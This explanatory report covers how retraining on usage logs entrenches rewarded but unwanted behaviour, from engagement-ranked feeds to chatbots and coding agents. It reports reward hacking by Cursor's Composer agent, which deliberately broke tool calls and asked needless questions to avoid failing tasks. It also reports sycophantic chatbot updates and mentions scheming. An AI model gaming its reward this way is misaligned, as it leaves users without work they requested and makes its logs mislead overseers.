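# How feedback loops entrench rewarded but unwanted behaviour in deployed AI systems

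## How a deployed system learns from its own results

A feedback loop forms in a deployed AI system when the system's outputs shape the data that engineers later use to train it. A video site shows people videos, records what they watch, and trains its next ranking model on those records. A company that runs a chatbot does much the same with conversations. This is common and mostly useful, since nobody can write down in advance which of a million videos a particular person will enjoy. But the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well last time, and the score is only a proxy for what the designers wanted. If behaviour they never asked for and may dislike scores well, the system can keep repeating it in later versions.

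### One turn of the loop

Someone finishes a video on YouTube and the site must offer another. Engineers call the rule that makes this choice the policy, and in practice it is a trained model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one that YouTube has used. The model condenses the person's watch history into a list of numbers *s*, holds another list *v* for each of about a million videos, and picks video *a* with probability

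π(a | s) ∝ exp(s · v_a / T)

so a closer match between viewer and video means better odds of selection. (*T* sets how heavily the policy favours its best matches.) The person watches to the end, or gives up after ten seconds. The site stores the choice and the response in a log. From the log, engineers compute a reward for the choice, which takes in what the person did later as well as at once, with later responses weighing less. Training then adjusts the model so that choices with high rewards become likelier, and the site puts the updated model in front of the next viewers. Retraining, in this sense, means updating a deployed model on logs that earlier versions of it helped to produce. The policy cannot practise in private: to learn what a video earns, the site has to show it to somebody.

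What the site's owners want is satisfied viewers, and no log contains satisfaction. It contains clicks, minutes watched, survey answers and return visits. Engineers therefore build a proxy reward, a measured quantity that stands in for what they want and that training pushes the system to increase. Much of it usually consists of engagement, the general name for measured use of a product. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, put the number of signals and combinations available at YouTube at around a hundred. They write the engineers' task as two nested problems. The inner one is training, which finds the model weights θ that best fit the proxy reward on the log *D*:

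θ*(Φ) = argmin_θ L(D; θ, Φ)

Here *L* is the training error and Φ is everything the engineers settle beforehand, including the definition of the reward itself. The outer problem is to choose Φ:

Φ* = argmax_Φ M(θ*(Φ))

where *M* stands for the company's headline metrics, measured on live users. Engineers solve this one by trial. They give versions of the product to random groups of users, compare the results (an A/B test), and keep what does best. Any process that chooses among models or settings by their results is an outer loop. At YouTube, agents built on language models now do much of the proposing and testing, while people supply the initial idea and review the numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a tie between the two levels: a model can get better at a badly defined reward while its viewers become less satisfied. The headline metrics are measurements too, so the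 same doubt applies to them.

A chatbot's policy chooses words instead of videos, and its feedback loop involves more people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta built fifteen successive chat models for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Once the product was public, Meta logged millions of conversations, filtered them for safety and privacy, and drew a sample. Annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. Engineers used these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which reply an annotator would prefer and so can score replies in bulk. They also trained models to predict what users would do, such as send another message within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up. They then trained the next chat model to write replies that scored well, and compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test.

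Meta judged those tests on two measures of engagement. Breadth was the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged, and depth was the amount of activity per engaged user. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the baseline. The annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and the predictions of user behaviour only helped to pick training examples. Users' reactions therefore shaped the training less directly than at YouTube, but the training still drew on their conversations, and Meta judged the resulting models by users' activity.

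### Profitable behaviour and misaligned behaviour

A behaviour in a deployed system is profitable if it earns more proxy reward than the alternatives, whether or not anyone makes money from it. It is misaligned if it raises the proxy reward while working against what designers or users want. Training reinforces profitable behaviour whether or not it is misaligned.

Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which is also when a chatbot wishes them a good night and tells them how lovely it was to talk. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to score flattery highly, even if users did not like the flattery itself.

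Rewarded behaviour can be wanted, as when a character keeps to the personality its creator wrote. Meta's annotators tagged replies that broke character and rewrote some of them, which rewarded staying in character. Violations fell from 26.6% of replies in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

A feedback loop can weaken good behaviour as well as reinforce bad behaviour. A chatbot that asks what the user means before answering is often doing the right thing, but users gave their thumbs-up to the answer rather than the question, so the models that predicted thumbs-ups came to prefer long replies over clarifying questions.

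Behaviour can be misaligned without being profitable, because profitability always depends on the alternatives. In an invented example, people watch a video with a misleading title for one minute before giving up. Showing it adds watch time and so raises the reward, at the viewer's expense. But people watch an honest video on the same subject for ten minutes, so training moves towards that one. If the honest video were removed from the catalogue, the misleading one might then earn the most reward of those left, even though the video, the viewers and the designers' wishes had not changed.

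Some of Meta's models occasionally repeated themselves until they exceeded the length limit. The feedback loop doesn't reinforce a malfunction like this unless the repetition raises the reward.

### How designers' intent reaches the system

Designers' intent affects a deployed system only through their decisions about what to measure, what to record, how training updates the model, and which version to release. If their intent changes none of these decisions, it doesn't change the next version, so a behaviour can spread even when designers don't want it to.

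OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had until then held sycophancy in check. If that is right, OpenAI's intent had shaped the model through the main signal, and had less influence once the balance of signals shifted. The company had no other reliable safeguard, since it ran no pre-release test for sycophancy and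 its A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version.

People tend to give higher ratings to things they already know. A model trained on YouTube users' ratings therefore predicts higher ratings for familiar videos, so the site shows more of them and recommendations grow repetitive. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a known bias in such systems. It can arise even when engineers are careful and predictions are accurate. The researchers' correction, now in use at YouTube, builds a preference for variety into the score by dividing each predicted rating by the average prediction for equally familiar items.

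A model can learn from its results without having a goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a trained model as a collection of patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions, even if a pattern is as simple as a reflex and nothing inside the model represents the consequences of those actions. So when the reward is flawed, the motivations that developers intended will usually not score best.

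Pressure towards a rewarded behaviour does not always produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have been rewarded, because the models never happened to try them.

The same behaviour can also have different origins. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical recommender that nudges people into a lengthy video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. A manager might want this and add a bonus for it to the reward. A sufficiently capable model might infer that viewers are reluctant to abandon a half-finished series, and recommend it for that reason. The behaviour can also arise without either of these. People who start a long series keep watching, the hours accumulate in the log, and retraining makes the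 system more likely to recommend the series. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to an AI system only when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective, so the third case involves no intent.

A viewer would find it hard to tell the three apart, but they call for different remedies. Someone has to overrule the manager. The planning model is harder to fix, because it may find another way to the same end once engineers block the first. In the extreme case, which Mallen and Shlegeris call scheming, a model behaves well in training because that gains it influence it can use later. Changing the reward or the log may be enough to fix the unplanned loop.

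Carroll and colleagues stress that none of this excuses the designers. Designers may intend the behaviour, as Meta did when it taught its characters to send pictures unprompted to raise engagement. They may neither intend it nor notice it for some time, as can happen with familiarity bias. Or they may tolerate it, releasing the system despite warnings because its metrics are good.

The GPT-4o update looks like toleration, at least in part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the version later released had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said this version felt off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters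 that the tone team had opened a channel to discuss it.

OpenAI went back to its March version, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had in effect called that version too sycophantic as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company can therefore tolerate a behaviour at release that it did not intend in training.

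### When the system changes its own data

The people in the loop can change as well as respond. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve, or because its users become easier to predict. They call the underlying effect auto-induced distributional shift, which means any change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. The shift may alter who uses the service, as when inflammatory news attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. It may also alter what the same people want, as when exposure to a false story makes it seem more credible.

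Krueger and colleagues regard it as a form of cheating when a news site's system improves its results by changing the users. But the designers should not be surprised, since they specified a goal (accurate predictions) without restricting how the system could reach it. Writing every forbidden method into the metric is impractical because nobody can list them all. The rest of this report uses "steering" to mean scoring better by changing people or data rather than by predicting or serving them better. A system that could steer does not necessarily do so. A learner may be unable to detect that steering improves its score, though Krueger and colleagues found in toy experiments that adding an outer loop can make this incentive take effect.

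A small model shows why such shifts are easy to misread. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, imagine one viewer with an attention span *x* and a recommender that shows a video of quality *q* at each step. Watch time is *q* · *x*. The attention span halves at each step, and the quality of the video just shown then tops it up:

x_next = 0.5x + q

With quality held at 1, the attention span levels off at 2, and so does watch time. If quality is then cut to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, then to 0.75, then to 0.625, and approaches 0.5. Halving quality first halves watch time and eventually quarters it, so an engineer who read only the first log entry after the cut would underestimate the damage. These numbers are illustrative. With retraining, the model changes as well as the viewer, and the two may or may not reach a stable point, where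 retraining the model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

Causing auto-induced shifts can also be the whole purpose of a system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a program that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and crashes become rarer, which changes the program's data as its designers intended but also makes its predictions false. An engineer who retrained it on the resulting log, without recording which drivers it had warned, would teach it that the situations it warned about are safe.

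Krueger and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem in real medical data. A model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relaxed their care because of the model's ratings, it would have removed the reason for their good results.

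## What engagement rewards count, and what they miss

### From predictions to a score

The proxy reward in a social media feed is usually a weighted sum. When someone opens Facebook, the ranking system collects the posts they could see and predicts, for each one, how likely they are to like it, comment on it or share it. Facebook (2021) gives the score of post *i* for viewer *j* at time *t* as

V_ijt = w_ijt1 · Y_ijt1 + w_ijt2 · Y_ijt2 + … + w_ijtk · Y_ijtk

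where each *Y* is a prediction about one action and each *w* is the weight on that action. The predictions come from models that have learned from users' past behaviour. The weights are the company's choice, and they can differ between people, since some users express themselves more through likes than through comments. Facebook says it sets them with the help of surveys about which interactions people find meaningful. An average user has more than 1,000 posts a day to rank, so a light model first cuts the list to about 500. Heavier models score those, and a last pass adds variety, for instance by breaking up a run of videos.

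Suppose the system has to rank two posts, a friend's photo of a puppy and a news article about immigration. People like the photo more often but comment more on the article. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weight | Puppy photo | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Seconds spent looking | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a comment | 5 or 30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
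| **Score if comments weigh 5** | | **0.50** | **0.45** |
| **Score if comments weigh 30** | | **0.75** | **1.45** |

Raising the weight on comments from 5 to 30 moves the article to the top, although the posts and predictions stay the same. The order flips at a weight of about 6.7. This can happen even if the person setting the weight isn't thinking about immigration and doesn't know that people argue under articles about it.

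Twitter, now X, published its own formula in spring 2023. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that it had the same structure, multiplying predicted probabilities by weights and adding the results. He considered the weights the most important part of the release. They were not in the code, because Twitter adjusts them too often to store them there. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed one reading of the first published version, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet.

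X still describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, now with predictions from a model based on Grok, its in-house language model. An unofficial reading of the code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for each post. Likes weigh 0.5, replies 5, and reports to moderators minus 234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have, so rare actions need large weights to affect the order of posts. Some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model puts the chance of a report at one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

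### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before, and staff feared that they might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main scroll of posts, would favour what friends and family shared. He told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of "relevant content" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on the site but said that the time they did spend would be more valuable. The company's internal documents gave the fall in engagement as a second motive, according to Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

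Staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's review of the documents for CNN, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they valued, and used earlier experiments to estimate how many more posts people write after receiving extra likes or comments. On the resulting scale, a like earned one point. A reaction emoji, including the angry face, or a reshare without added text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

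A stranger's five-word insult could therefore earn nine points. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, told CNN that the company appeared not to have asked people about the content of posts and comments. It had asked about reshares, and it gave them points even though many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

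The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher then checked the company's data and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the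 comments under them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. In a memo that November, the researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this pattern at their audience's expense.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and told Facebook's researchers that "you use what works". In other memos, data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

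Most of this evidence is weaker than an experiment. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had an interest in blaming the new ranking, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. The click data show a correlation, but a provocative article could attract both clicks and angry comments without the ranking causing either. Still, the complaints came from several countries and people with different interests. They also fit the ranking's weights, because anyone who wants a larger audience has a reason to provoke comments if each comment earns 30 points whatever its tone.

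Facebook's staff proposed several repairs. One was to limit posts that had reached, through reshares, people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Another was to weaken the part of the score that raised a post if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, this second repair reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook adopted it for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stands for meaningful social interactions.

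The company cut the value of an angry reaction from five points to 1.5, and staff then planned to set it to zero from around October 2020. When deciding between zero and half a point, they had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

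Facebook disputed that it had made its users angry. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that the metric was no "sea change", since the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to reduce the damage. Stone was answering a stronger charge than his colleagues had made in the memos. They had written that the ranking rewarded anger, which could be true even if most of the anger came from elsewhere.

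### What audits find in ranked feeds

Angry posts might do well on a platform because people choose to follow angry accounts. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without ranking.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, made this comparison with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and hid them during collection. Meanwhile, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged its author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political,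 they also judged whether it was hostile to the other side and whether it changed how they felt about that side.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, each by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

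Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed increased time spent on the site, so the ranking was succeeding on engagement while choosing political tweets that users wanted less.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a platform which tests for repeat visits would want its users in a good mood. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Ranking seems to have favoured strong emotion in general, especially anger.

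These results call for caution because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users at large, and because people don't normally fill in a questionnaire about every tweet. The ranking may also influence the chronological feed, since people follow accounts they first met in the ranked feed, and people who post learn to write what the ranking rewards. If so, the comparison understates the effect, because some of it is present in both feeds.

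Later audits had similar results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites studies by Corsi (2024) and Ye and colleagues (2025) that found X amplifying political content and content from low-credibility sources. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with 1,120 accounts run by language models. Each account had one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey of political types. For 24 days from the US election of November 2024, the accounts read both feeds on X and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They saw posts more than 200,000 times.

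The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological one. Ranking did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it reduced the amount shown to right-leaning accounts. Because each persona's behaviour was fixed, the researchers could vary only the age, gender or location visible to X. These changes made almost no difference on average across all personas, but they shifted the content in one direction or the other for particular personas.

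This audit used artificial accounts, which can't show what a person would have wanted, so it can't replicate Milli and colleagues' finding about preferences. It also doesn't establish why the feed leaned right. The researchers saw only what X displayed, so the cause could be the engagement weights, another part of the ranking, or how people on X behaved in the weeks after the election. The findings on toxic and polarising posts are easier to attribute to engagement, because they match those of the 2023 audit even though the two audits used different methods and were 21 months apart.

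Such comparisons don't always show that the ranking is at fault. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some of the demand was already there. Many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these channels step by step. How ranked feeds affect users' own views is a separate and harder question.

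### Why people engage with what they would not choose

People act on impulse, so what they click on can differ from what they want on reflection. Drivers, for example, slow down to look at a crash without wanting more crashes. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula gave no weight to pausing on a post while scrolling, because such a weight would promote posts that people can't help staring at. By JOPR's reading, X's newer code does give a small weight to each second a viewer is predicted to spend on a post.

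Milli and colleagues point to a theoretical analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues of platforms that serve people's impulses while giving them little they value on reflection. A toy model shows how this can happen. Someone is watching short videos. Each is worth *v* to them on reflection, and takes up time that they could have spent on something worth *c*. After each video there is a probability *p* that they watch another on impulse. Otherwise they stop and think. If *v* is less than *c*, they quit the first time they think, so on average they watch

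N = 1 / (1 − p)

videos and end up with a net value of (v − c) / (1 − p). Let *v* be 2 and *c* be 3. If *p* is 0.5, they watch two videos and lose 2. If the ranking finds videos that raise *p* to 0.9, they watch ten and lose 10. Engagement has grown fivefold, and so has the loss. Another viewer, who sat down to watch ten videos worth 4 each, gains 10. The log contains ten views for both of them.

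Harm can also come too late to affect the score. A Facebook employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. If so, tracking return visits gives a company some protection. But when someone leaves after a year, their departure doesn't show which posts drove them away. And if the harm is overuse, more return visits look like success. The researcher who wrote the November 2018 memo compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until customers learn what it does to them.

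Posts can also harm people who never see them. Someone who enjoys an insulting joke about a political opponent may want more of the same even after careful thought, and the opponent's preferences don't affect the score. Milli and colleagues found a sign of this when they re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

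Asking people what they want can therefore correct for impulse but not for harm to others. The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Platforms also rarely have such answers. Facebook lets users ask to see less of something, but this lowers the score of similar posts only temporarily, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Most people also click far more often than they explain what they want.

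### Which effects were unintended

Companies and their critics call the effects of engagement ranking "unintended", which can mean that nobody foresaw them or only that nobody wanted them. Facebook's 2018 ranking change had effects of both kinds.

Publishers lost traffic, including the local news site Topix, which lost 53% in half a year. Facebook had warned that this was likely and accepted it. But the new metric also had an effect the company had not planned: in India, it reduced the number of people using Facebook each day on Android phones. Staff found the drop in April 2018 and offset it by recommending more videos. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a similar mix.

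The angrier politics also seems to have surprised Facebook at first, but the company knew of the effect from late 2018 and partly kept it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, and that the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. Staff had described the problem in writing by November 2018 and had the parties' accounts by April 2019. The first change to the reshare score for civic and health posts came about a year later, and Zuckerberg declined to extend it if engagement would suffer.

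Weakening reshares was harder than adding video in India, because more video brought users back while weaker reshares risked reducing comments. The speed of each repair is therefore weak evidence by itself of how much anyone cared. Stepanov's memo is better evidence because it states that a repair could not noticeably lower the metric. That metric rewarded the provocative posts, which made it hard for any effective repair to meet the condition.

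The companies' best defence is that the alternatives have drawbacks too. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a leaked internal presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?", in which an employee described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal". Usage fell at once wherever Facebook switched ranking off. The same employee thought that ranking devalued friendship, because people could add contacts freely and rely on the algorithm to hide the dull ones, and that this also let bad content spread further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A fall in usage doesn't prove that people are worse off, for the reasons in the toy model. But Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which gives the defence some support outside politics.

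In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child, and awarded $6 million. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Both companies asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict. The judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

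The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, which goes further than blaming them for an accident. But the verdict concerns one user and the services' overall design, so it doesn't show how much of her harm came from ranking. The Facebook memos remain more direct evidence of what a company knew about its ranking and when.

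## What the logs record and what they leave out

The log records how people responded to what the system showed them, but not how they would have responded to everything else. No choice of weights in a ranking formula can make up for those gaps. Engineers also discard some records before training. A behaviour can therefore spread because the evidence against it never reached the training data.

### What a missing click means

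Suppose a viewer's history on a video site contains no clicks on cooking videos. She may dislike them, the site may never have offered her any, or it may have put them so far down the page that she didn't scroll to them. A list of clicks looks the same in all three cases. If engineers treat every missing click as a dislike, the model predicts that she has little interest in cooking. The site then keeps cooking videos away from her, and the next log seems to confirm the prediction.

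It helps to record what the site displayed as well as what people clicked, but people may not have looked at every video displayed. People click more on items near the top of a list, whatever those items are, which is called position bias. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, model this by multiplying an item's appeal by n^−0.8, where *n* is its place in the list. This factor roughly matches measured click rates, and is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth. Users in the model choose the item with the highest product, so the tenth item must appeal to them more than six times as much as the first to be chosen over it. A recommender that learns from raw clicks treats the advantage of first place as part of the item's appeal, which favours keeping the item there.

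Some logs record a lack of response as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training experiment with a code editor that suggests the next piece of code. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer edits something else, the editor reports a rejection. Training therefore counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer only looked away to answer the phone.

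### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes these problems. It uses the term "direct feedback loop" for cases where a model influences which data it will later learn from, as with the cooking videos. The paper notes that engineers commonly train such models with standard methods, although in theory they should use bandit algorithms, which weigh the immediate reward expected from one option against what could be learned by trying another. Because bandit algorithms may not handle the number of options in a real product, the paper suggests that engineers can instead randomise some of the system's choices or keep the model from influencing some of the data.

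In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the product choices improve, people may click more or less on the reviews, and the second system learns from that change even though its reviews are the same. The engineers who run the review system won't find the cause in their own log. The two systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose models predict share prices. A bug in one model changes how that firm trades, which can change what the other firm's model does.

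Sculley and colleagues draw on engineering experience and don't measure how common either loop is. They add that loops are harder to detect when their effects build up gradually, as can happen if engineers rarely update a model.

### Cursor's coding agent

The company Cursor updates one of its models several times a day. It makes a code editor, and its model Composer is a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits a programmer's code. Companies train such agents mainly in simulated programming environments. It is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so Cursor added training on real use, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

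Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then trains the model on those rewards, tests that it hasn't become noticeably worse, and releases it if it passes. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model does. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data would carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

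In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the new training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, made dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely, and reduced delays by 10.3%. Cursor was reporting on its own product and gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, these measures seem closer than clicks to what programmers want, since someone who finds a broken edit will usually remove it.

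The same training also produced two cases of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions Composer issues to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

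In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking a worse choice than a risky edit, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

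### What a discarded record is worth

Cursor hasn't published its reward values, so the ones here are invented. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. A task with a 30% chance of success is therefore worth −0.4. A broken call whose record Cursor discards is worth 0, which is better. Dodging pays whenever 2p − 1 is negative, so on every task with less than a 50% chance of success.

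A behaviour such as making a broken call can spread even if it never enters the training data, because failed attempts do enter it and make the model less likely to attempt similar tasks. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, so the broken call gains some of the probability that the attempt loses. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, leaving the broken call out of the data has exactly the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. The model doesn't need to plan this, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately".

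Many training methods first subtract the average reward, so that only better-than-average results strengthen a behaviour. Discarding a record then has the same effect as giving it an average score. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the model averages +0.2 over all its tasks. Dodging a task so that its record is discarded is then better for the model's score than attempting it whenever the chance of success is below 60%.

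Discarding records also makes the product look better in the log than it is. Suppose users bring 200 tasks, 100 with an 80% chance of success and 100 with a 30% chance.

| | Attempts every task | Dodges the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 110 | 80 |
| Records kept | 200 | 100 |
| Success rate in the log | 55% | 80% |
| Average reward, broken calls discarded | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Average reward, broken calls count −1 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

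The model that dodges solves 30 fewer tasks, but an engineer who read only the log would think it was much better than the other model. Counting each broken call as −1 removes the advantage of dodging. Attempting a task then scores higher on average whenever the chance of success, *p*, is above zero, because the average score for an attempt is 2*p* − 1. A milder penalty of −0.2 would only reduce the problem, because dodging would still score higher on tasks with less than a 40% chance of success.

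Clarifying questions need a different fix because they are sometimes right. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed edit earns −1, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1 for the user's lost time. If a request is ambiguous, an immediate edit might succeed 30% of the time and an edit after a question 80%, so editing at once is worth −0.4 and asking is worth 0.5. If a request is clear but hard, the edit might succeed 40% of the time either way, so editing at once is worth −0.2 and asking is worth −0.3. The model should therefore ask only in the first case. But if a question always earns 0, the model does better by asking in both cases, and a fixed penalty of −1 would make it ask in neither. To get both right, engineers have to credit the question with the result of the edit that follows it. Meta's thumbs-up data undervalued clarifying questions, which is the opposite fault to always giving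 them 0.

Cursor had earlier used the same arithmetic on purpose. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and bad suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing nothing is better rewarded when the chance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The reward of 0 for doing nothing gave Tab users fewer interruptions with almost no drawback, but it left Composer users without the work they had asked for.

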